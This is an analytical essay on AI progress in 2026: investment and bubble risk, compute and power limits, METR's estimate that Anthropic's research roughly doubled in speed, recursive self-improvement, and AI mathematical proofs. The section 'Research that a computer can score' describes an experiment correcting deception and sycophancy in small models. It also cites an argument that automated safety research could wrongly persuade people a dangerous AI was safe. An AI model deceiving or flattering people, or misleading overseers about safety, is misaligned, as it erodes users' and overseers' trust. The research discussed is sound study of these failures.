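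The calculation cannot show whether AI is a bubble, because the income depends on what AI will be able to do. Sales of $2.3 trillion are roughly 2% of the world economy. AI would be worth more than that if it could take over a large share of office work, but might not be if it still has today's weaknesses. The condition "if investment continues" in a forecast is therefore partly circular, because investors will keep paying for more capable models only if the last ones were capable enough to sell.

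### The argument over the bubble in late 2026

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues that compute costs more to supply than it is worth to its users. In October he pointed out that token spending was growing more slowly, and that profit margins and revenue per worker had not improved at large American companies outside the biggest technology firms. He also found that venture capitalists had backed 80% of the top 1% of AI spenders, according to Ma (2026), in *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case*. These customers may be paying for AI with investors' money rather than with what AI earns them.

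AI companies' own sales are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of his claim. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were paying roughly nine times as much as a year before. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, written for Epoch AI, Jaime Sevilla (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Spending can slow while demand grows if prices fall or if suppliers have nothing left to sell. Demand could also disappear quickly when funding does, if many of the keenest customers are young companies that depend on venture capital.

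Slok's observation about ordinary companies is what we would expect if Narayanan is right that adoption is slow. Slow adoption may be a bigger danger to investors than to AI. Mills reports that Ioannis Antonoglou, a co-founder of the start-up Reflection AI, thinks businesses may need one or two decades to redesign their operations around AI. Servers bought today will wear out long before then. Investors could therefore be right that AI will eventually transform the economy and still lose their money, as many railway investors did.

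Lenders have already become more careful. Companies around the world issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June but only $23 billion in September. "Neoclouds", smaller companies that borrow to buy chips and rent them out, are in the most trouble. In October the yield on bonds from CoreWeave, one of the largest, rose above 15%. Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to lose their independence by 2030.

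The biggest companies can still raise money. In a single week in late October, SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing and Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds. Ed Yardeni, a veteran market analyst, thinks that shortages of capital, electricity and political goodwill could even prolong the boom by preventing companies from overbuilding. On 19 November, American share indexes fell to seven-month lows because of worries about AI, while Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors were becoming more selective, which fits Yardeni's view better than it fits a general collapse. But with debt rising and cash flow shrinking, spending is very unlikely to keep growing by 84% a year for long. At that rate, the four companies' annual spending would reach about $1.3 trillion after one more year and about $4.5 trillion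 after three.

### Chips

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published by Epoch AI in 2024, examined the physical limits on scaling and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, and reaching it would require growth of about fourfold a year. The study left open whether anybody would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Companies have since shown that they are willing to spend that much, at least in 2026.

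The supply of chips has grown more slowly than the forecast needs. Luke Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that pace, growth in total capacity will also slow towards 2.5-fold a year, because older chips will make up a shrinking share of the total.

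Computing power that grows 2.5-fold a year increases 39-fold over four years, compared with 256-fold if it grows fourfold a year. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year through 2026 and then grew only 2.5-fold a year, as fast as chip sales, the largest run in 2030 would use about 3 × 10²⁸ operations, or 1,500 times GPT-4's compute. One company could still reach the figure that continued fourfold growth would give by using 6.6 times its current share of the world's chips, but it would then have fewer left to serve customers, whose payments finance the chips.

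Newer chips can do slightly more than their raw computing power suggests. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold. This makes agents cheaper to run for customers and during reinforcement learning.

China has far less computing power than the United States. In 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in Epoch AI's database of AI supercomputers, and China had 15%. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips use more energy. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a fivefold lead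 amounts to about 21 months and a fourteenfold lead to nearly three years. Chinese companies may be less far behind in capability, because algorithms spread between countries much more easily than chips do.

### Electricity and construction

American companies can buy more chips than they can easily power. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports International Energy Agency figures suggesting that power production and grids are barely keeping up. The projected increase in power demand is about as large as Great Britain's demand. Worldwide, 93 large "AI factories" have been built or planned, with a projected total capacity of about 50 gigawatts, an average of roughly half a gigawatt each.

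Epoch AI's 2024 study estimated that the largest training run it considered would need about six gigawatts, as much power as 11 average AI factories. It projected single sites of one to five gigawatts by 2030, so a developer would probably have to divide the run between several sites, which is possible if they can exchange data very quickly.

Doubling the electricity supply by 2030 would not by itself sustain the present growth in chips. To get 39 times as much computing from twice as much power, companies would need chips about 20 times as efficient. Epoch AI has estimated that the leading chips become about 40% more efficient each year, which would make them roughly four times as efficient by 2030. Twice the power would then support about eight times as much computing. AI could take some of the electricity that data centres now use for other work, and companies could build their own power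 stations. Otherwise, either demand for electricity will exceed the forecast or computing power will grow much more slowly than it does now.

Building data centres also takes time, so companies are already deciding how much compute they will have in 2028. In October Microsoft lowered its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. Meta expects to begin leasing sites in Texas in 2028 and Louisiana in 2029, at an expected construction cost of $41 billion. If share prices collapsed next year, many of the data centres under construction would still open, perhaps under new owners.

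### Human-written text

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, after adjusting for quality and for how many times developers can usefully train a model on it. It expected developers to run out of this text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens of text would be enough to train a model with roughly 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion operations, or 2.7 × 10²⁸. This is about a seventh of the largest run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. It is also almost exactly the size that the growth in chip sales would allow, so the supply of text may not limit training much sooner than the supply of chips.

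Developers who run short of human-written text have several substitutes. They can add images, video and sound, though an hour of video may teach a model less about law or mathematics than an hour of reading. They can have models write new text and discard the bad examples. They can also move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which needs tasks that can be scored rather than more text. A shortage of text has not visibly slowed the improvement of the best models so far. It is likely to matter most in subjects where no computer can check the answer, because developers can't easily tell good model-written text from bad in those subjects.

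### What slower growth would do to timelines

If a milestone such as AGI required 1,000 times today's effective compute, it would be log(1,000)/log(11.25), or 2.9, years away at the growth rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, 11.25-fold a year. If spending on hardware stopped growing, the rate would lose the factor of 2.5 that comes from spending and fall to 4.5-fold a year, and the milestone would be log(1,000)/log(4.5), or 4.6, years away. The 1,000-fold target is an assumption for comparing the two scenarios. Nobody knows the real requirement, and more compute might never be enough.

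Algorithmic progress might slow as well, so the right-hand column of the table assumes a lower rate.

| Spending on hardware | Wait if algorithms improve threefold a year | Wait if they improve twofold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 2.9 years | 3.4 years |
| Stays flat | 4.6 years | 6.3 years |
| Falls by half, then stays flat | 5.1 years | 6.9 years |
| Falls by 80%, then stays flat | 5.7 years | 7.8 years |

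The end of spending growth causes most of the delay, and the fall itself adds little. Cutting spending in half makes the wait only about six months longer than it would be under flat spending, because chips and algorithms together improve 4.5-fold a year, which soon makes up for a one-time cut.

Slower growth would also make the late 2020s the most likely time for a breakthrough in capability. While effective compute grows elevenfold a year, AI passes many possible thresholds in quick succession. If AI isn't superhuman by 2030 and growth then slows, a breakthrough becomes less likely in each later year than in the years before it. Erdil's estimates follow this pattern. So if AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, it may not come soon afterwards either.

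### Crashes, plateaus and deliberate slowdowns

In a crash, investors would stop funding AI companies, and companies would cancel orders and some would go bankrupt. But the chips would still exist, and whoever bought them from a failed neocloud could rent them out cheaply, so researchers with money would get more compute for it. The strongest AI companies would also have time to adjust. The $146.6 billion Anthropic had at the end of September would have covered more than two years of operating expenses at its third-quarter rate, even with no revenue, although its long-term commitments would make its position harder.

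Russell hopes that a crash would bring a decade of respite. In this example, even an 80% fall in spending on hardware would delay the milestone by only about three to five years. A ten-year delay would also require algorithmic progress to slow from threefold to about 1.3-fold a year. Progress could slow that much if companies dismissed most of their researchers and the rest had to stop large experiments. Such a slowdown is less plausible now than in the 1980s, because AI already has paying customers and governments consider it important to national security.

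Spending is more likely to plateau than to crash, since the projection of $1 trillion a year through 2030 is already flat. Progress would then slow gradually over several years, and people might mistake the slowdown for proof that current methods had reached their ceiling. To check, they would need to measure whether each additional unit of compute still added as much capability as before. If it did, the limit would be money or power, and progress could speed up again when more of either became available.

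A deliberate slowdown leaves the money, chips and researchers in place. If reaching the milestone took six much stronger models, the waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed in November would add up to 12 to 18 months, but only if all work stopped during them. People and older models could keep working, and new chips would continue to arrive, so the real delay would probably be shorter. If large training runs were banned for two years while computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, companies would have about six times as much of it when the ban ended and could catch up quickly, unless the rules also limited chips.

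Such a slowdown depends on a political decision, so past trends are of very little use in predicting it. Companies are unlikely to slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from Anthropic's prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company will slow its development only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI.

A deliberate slowdown in AI development could also slow investment. According to *AI bubble fears* (Burton, 2026), share prices fell sharply in early November after the Democrats' midterm victory raised fears of an AI slowdown. A 90-day wait would use up only about 4% of a server's six-year life, which most owners could absorb. Two years without better models to sell would use up a third of it, and companies that had borrowed to buy servers might fail before the rules allowed them to continue.

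## Whether AI can speed up its own development

Money, chips and electricity limit how fast companies can add compute, but about half of recent progress has come from research into better algorithms. If AI can do a growing share of that research, progress could speed up even with flat hardware spending. In full recursive self-improvement, each better model would also speed up the development of the next. AI companies are working towards this. Lermen (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and that in May Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

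### From an idea to the next model

A typical piece of AI research starts with an idea, such as a new way to filter training text. A researcher writes the code, runs a small experiment, studies the result and, if it looks good, tries again at a larger scale. The few ideas that still work go into the next full training run. Current models write most of the code and can often run the experiment and read the score. They are less reliable at choosing which idea to try or noticing when a good score is misleading.

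Successful research contributes to further AI development in several ways. A better training method takes months to produce a better model. A more efficient way of running an existing model can let the same chips run more copies of it within weeks. Staff can improve the software around a model in a day.

Any step that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster AI research can go. If AI does half of the work instantly and people do the other half at their old speed, research goes only twice as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI has to take over 90% of the work. A large training run also occupies the chips for weeks, however quickly somebody wrote the code. As researchers use up the easier ideas, each further improvement takes more effort to find.

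### A simple model of the loop

Economists describe this race between growing effort and harder ideas with a short formula. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much it gets out of a given amount of compute, and let E be research effort:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

- **λ** describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort doubles the growth rate. A lower value means that researchers increasingly duplicate one another's work.
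- **β** describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, software that is twice as good grows only half as fast for the same effort.
- **c** is a constant that sets the overall speed.

While people do the research, E grows about as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, software that is twice as good supplies roughly twice the effort, because the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. E then grows in step with A, and the formula becomes:

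growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if β is larger, even though the number of automated researchers keeps growing. Each doubling of A takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before, which is about 87% as long when λ − β = 0.2 and about 115% as long when λ − β = −0.2. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

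| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| −0.2 | 6.9 months | 20.9 months | 10.1 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. In the top row, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.9 years, so the formula must stop applying before then. The bottom row shows no such runaway growth, but the software still improves a thousandfold in a decade without any new chips.

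Published estimates usually give the ratio λ/β, which has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, and they fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated the ratio from the history of several kinds of software. For the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records, they found about 0.8. Their estimates for some other fields, including computer vision, were above 1, with wide margins of error. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. If λ is 1, the top row of the table corresponds to a ratio of 1.25 and the bottom row to 0.83, so we can't tell from the existing estimates which row is closer to the truth.

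Historical estimates may also overstate the loop's strength. Researchers in these fields were getting faster computers throughout, so some of the progress counted in the formula as the result of their effort may have come from the better hardware.

### Experiments need chips

The main objection to the model is that it treats research as if it required only thinking. AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, which use the same scarce chips as training and serving customers. Without spare chips, even a million automated researchers could not run the experiments they proposed.

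Suppose that research effort, E, depends equally on labour and compute, so that it is the square root of their product. This is a Cobb–Douglas function, which is standard in economics. If AI supplies the labour and the stock of chips is fixed, E grows only as the square root of A, and the exponent in the formula falls from λ − β to λ/2 − β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, it falls from 0.2 to −0.3, so each doubling would take 23% longer than the one before, instead of 13% less time. A bottleneck of ordinary strength could therefore stop the explosion.

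Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, which has the opposite effect. If a new method halves the compute needed to train any model, researchers can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. The exponent returns to 0.2 if small experiments are informative enough, but stays near −0.3 if researchers have to test each idea at close to the size of the largest models, because those keep growing.

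In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used staffing and compute data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour and compute could replace each other. When they measured total research compute, labour could replace compute fairly well. When they instead counted how many experiments at the size of the leading models a company could run, labour could hardly replace compute at all. Data from four companies over ten years aren't enough to choose between these results.

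Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, interprets METR's findings as showing that research at Anthropic sped up about twofold over the past year because labour grew faster while compute did not. He thinks this rules out the strictest version of the compute-bottleneck objection, held by some economists, under which extra labour would have made little difference. He still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck somewhat later. He also thinks improvements that work only at large scale could be a further obstacle.

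An AI that was very good at choosing experiments could make more progress with the same number of chips, so how much limited computing power slows AI research depends partly on how well the AI chooses.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development in practice comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict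 reviewed that person's work.

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had scores for models Anthropic had never released, but neither asked for nor received access to the models. The scores came from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with their rate of increase between March 2024 and October 2025.

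| Basis of the estimate | Speed since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's judgement from all its evidence | About 2 times, on well-specified tasks |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed moved the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The tests are also close to saturation, so the scores depend on a shrinking number of hard questions. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests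 than other companies' models.

The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. With public models alone, one can argue that Anthropic made a single jump when it introduced Mythos, its larger class of model, and then continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule that out, and notes that the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR included the latest ones. But a pseudonymous forum user replotted the points in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit them quite well. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow for a stretch before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster.

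METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. Tadepalli suspects that extra compute for experiments explains some of it, which is compatible with METR's finding because experiments are a separate use of the chips. METR subjectively estimated AI's share of the speed-up at 80%, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. One researcher said colleagues once passed over some experiments because coding a single idea could take up to two days, whereas now they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Factors other than AI probably also played a large part in late 2025.

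METR also reported that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". In October 2026, therefore, the speed-up came mainly from people working faster with AI's help.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny says the missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also withdrew from a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster.

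The findings still have some value despite the redactions, because METR kept control of its conclusions, could disclose where the redactions mattered, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But much of the redacted material is the evidence that would help most in judging whether the speed-up will continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which the public has to take on trust.

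### What a doubling implies about researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two if their research is producing progress twice as fast. She took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment.

Cotra starts from the fact that capability grows through better software and more training compute, and that only software progress has sped up. If each used to supply half of the growth, software progress has to be three times as fast to double the overall rate, because its contribution must rise from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original total. Cotra uses two to three times, to allow for the possibility that AI caused only part of the speed-up. Software progress depends on labour and on compute for experiments. If they matter equally and compute hasn't sped up, labour has to increase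 by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas faster, so she thinks the factor for labour may now be about ten.

Cotra compares this to a researcher who experiences ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. That is much better than having ten colleagues, who would have to divide up the work and keep one another informed.

Cotra's estimate is close to one from Anthropic's employees, who said in informal Slack polls that the company's most capable internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. Both figures are uncertain. The staff voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure assumes that labour and compute matter equally, which the studies of the compute bottleneck leave open.

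Other estimates are lower. In a July note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa examined Anthropic's figures on how much more code its researchers were producing. He gave several reasons why the amount of code could grow much faster than the amount of useful research. AI may write longer programs to do the same job. It also greatly speeds up the writing of low-stakes code that nobody would otherwise have written and that may be worth only 5–20% as much as ordinary code. Kwa guessed that making the researchers about 3.5 times as productive would double the overall pace of progress, and that this could happen within a year or so. The note gives his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

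People's estimates of their own productivity have often been wrong. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated their gains. Experiments, by contrast, can underestimate the gains. When METR tried to measure AI's effect on programmers by having them do some tasks without it, 30% to 50% of them said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so METR treats the speed-up reported in its February 2026 update as a lower bound.

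### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy addresses this question. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI plausibly be the cause.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate of just under two but allowing that the true figure might exceed two. METR, which had seen the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe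 from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's position changed quickly after that. In early November it stated in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

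The policy allows a threshold to be declared met based on what the company expects, so the announcement is partly a forecast by the company best placed to make one. Cotra thinks METR's figures show that the threshold had already been crossed, but this depends on how one reads them. Lifland and colleagues, for example, attribute only a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself, and METR's comparison period may not have been the fastest that Anthropic had sustained before. Either way, the threshold marks a faster pace, and reaching it does not guarantee that the pace will keep rising.

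### Research that a computer can score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* describes an August 2026 experiment in which AI conducted the research itself. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). An agent proposed a training method, tried it, checked the score on a test of that behaviour and then tried something else. The method also had to preserve the model's general abilities.

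The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures. The improvements held up when the researchers checked the best methods on tests the agents had not used, on long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents had not merely learned to raise one score.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a safe one, while the researchers closed 20%. Starting from human ideas did not help the agents.

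Eight hours is a short time for a person to develop a training method, which would normally take many more experiments over several weeks. The agents' advantage came from repeated testing, which they can do without getting tired, but it depends on having a test that quickly shows whether they have succeeded. This is why the study's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures. Much of AI research has such tests, as Patel argues, so the result suggests that AI could soon automate a large part of it.

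When nobody has such a test, the quality of the research depends on choosing the right thing to do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton), also from August, measured how well models make such choices by asking them which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. It collected the preferences of experienced safety researchers and kept 92 pairs on which they tended to agree. The best model chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for an experienced human and 50% for guessing.

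Random guessing on only 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from luck. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The test has too few pairs to show that models had got worse, but the newer models showed no sign of the improvement seen almost everywhere else over the same months.

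The experts' preferences are also an imperfect standard. A proposal that most researchers like can fail, and a machine with better judgement than theirs would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. Anthropic chose agreement with people because it had no better measure for work this hard to verify. A stronger test would follow the proposals for a year or two to see which ones succeeded. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. It labels each one with reviewers' scores for the soundness of its method, which is easier to judge than its importance.

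A company whose AI had poor judgement could still run many more experiments, but it would waste compute and so tighten the bottleneck. If only one idea in 50 is any good and a machine can't tell which, making it think ten times as fast mainly lengthens the queue of experiments waiting for chips. This is why the AI Futures Project's forecast depends so heavily on growth in research taste. TASTE suggests that this growth may be slower than the group expects, at least for research on safety. Poor judgement could also be dangerous. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerous AI was safe, even if none of the machines involved were trying to deceive them.

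### Faster progress and a runaway loop

Experts agree that AI has begun to help with its own development, but they disagree about what happens next. Davidson splits this disagreement into two questions. The first is how soon AI will be able to do all of AI research, and the METR findings have led him to expect this considerably sooner. The second is whether progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. He has become only moderately more confident that it would, and writes that it "could go either way".

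The past year provides much better evidence on the first question than on the second. While AI takes over a growing share of the work, research effort rises both because the machines get better and because they replace more of the slow human steps. The second effect ends when no human steps are left. Under the square-root rule that Cotra uses, a rise in effective labour from one to four to nine would make software progress two and then three times as fast. This acceleration would look like the start of an explosion, but it could happen just as easily if β were larger than λ, in which case progress would start to slow soon after AI took over the last human steps.

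Cotra makes the best case that AI will speed up its own development at an ever faster rate. If AI already lets a researcher do a year's work in about a month, better models will soon shorten that further, and she calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her case gets some support from sceptics' forecasts that now look too low. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Kwa guessed that a doubling would take about a year, which also looks too slow, because METR's central estimate came close to one within four months. People who expected limited compute to stop the gains immediately have been wrong so far.

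Sceptics point first to how narrow the evidence is. Most of it comes from one company, over one year, on tasks with clear answers, and a plausible change in METR's statistical assumptions nearly removes the speed-up. Part of the faster progress may have come from the switch to reinforcement learning, which offered easy improvements that will run out. Nobody has observed what happens when research labour grows a hundredfold without a matching increase in chips. Everything METR has published is compatible with Naam's estimate that the self-improvement loop is still several times too weak to sustain itself, and with Erdil's doubts about a software-only explosion.

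Davidson argues that if extra labour from AI did not cause the faster progress, research must have become more productive for the effort that went into it. That suggests a different part of the feedback loop, the progress gained from a given amount of research effort, is stronger. This argument is weaker if reinforcement learning explains the change, because a one-time supply of easy improvements is little evidence of how hard later ones will be.

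The clearest evidence of a runaway loop would be equal gains in capability arriving at shorter and shorter intervals after AI had taken over a company's research, while the company's compute grew no faster than before. AI has not yet taken over the research at any company, so this test cannot begin. An earlier sign would be if the speed-up kept rising over the next year while the share of automated work rose only a little. Anthropic could track this internally, but outsiders would need some of the figures that it removed from METR's report.

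Automating AI research could matter a great deal even if it did not make progress keep accelerating. Davidson estimates that full automation would still make progress two to three times as fast. A thousandfold increase in effective compute would then take between 12 and 18 months, instead of 2.9 years at the recent rate.

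## What AI still does badly, and whether the gaps are closing

In May 2026 a language model for the first time settled a fairly well-known mathematical problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Six months later a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Yet when Hong tested leading models that November on ordinary work from Epoch AI's office, none met the standard expected of an employee. Anyone who thinks current methods lack something essential has to explain which abilities office work requires that proving the Riemann hypothesis does not.

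### The mathematical results

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points at which the Riemann zeta function equals zero. It implies that a smooth formula predicts how many prime numbers lie below a number x, with an error not much larger than √x. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis and of a more general version. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

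A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiled, stated the hypothesis correctly, and proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written independently in different programming languages, then accepted it.

Theoretical computer science also had a surprise in October, when OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some way of setting n variables to true or false satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the exponent of the AI's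 algorithm grows in proportion to n × log log n/√(log n). The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work. But it shrinks too slowly for the algorithm to be useful in practice. Ignoring constants, the factor is about 0.7 for a million variables and still 0.36 for 10¹⁰⁰.

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems run by Epoch AI, shows the same change on a test with a fixed scale. The best model solved about 5% of its top level, Tier 4, when Epoch introduced that level in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

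### What kind of ability the proofs show

Open problems, unlike benchmark problems, have no known answers that could leak into training data, so solving one is unusually clear evidence of ability. It is also hard to argue that AI just happened to solve the famous problems that suited it. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

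Brute search doesn't explain all of these results. One example is an old puzzle about how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four colours with an arrangement of 1,581 points, and OpenAI's AI has since ruled out five. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) explains that the AI proved that any five-colouring could be turned into one whose coloured regions were mathematically well behaved, and then that no such colouring exists. Mathematicians had studied well-behaved colourings before, but nobody had used them to settle the question for all colourings. William Gasarch, a computer scientist, had initially assumed that the AI had searched for an arrangement larger than de Grey's.

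That is a new combination of known ideas, which is the kind of advance Patel expects automated AI researchers to make. It is unclear whether the Riemann proof contains anything more novel. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize the problem partly because solving it should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. According to Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet tell whether it contains either. It does draw on an unusually wide range of mathematics. On a first look, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, thought it used the full power of two large modern areas of number theory and geometry. Alpöge admitted that he had little mastery of some of this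 mathematics.

The amount of human help varied widely. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it found a new related result. The November proof came after Alpöge had worked with Claude for months and steered it towards a promising analogy. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this proof seems to have needed its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Anthropic reached independently of OpenAI, is at the other extreme. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, using 14 million tokens of output, or roughly 10 million words.

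AI still fails at most of the open mathematical problems it attempts. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, including the unique games conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate answers. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given, which means it tried more than 3,700. That rate is only weak evidence against its ability, since a person who solved one in twelve of the major problems they attempted would be the greatest mathematician who ever lived. However, the headlines cover its successes and leave out its much more frequent failures.

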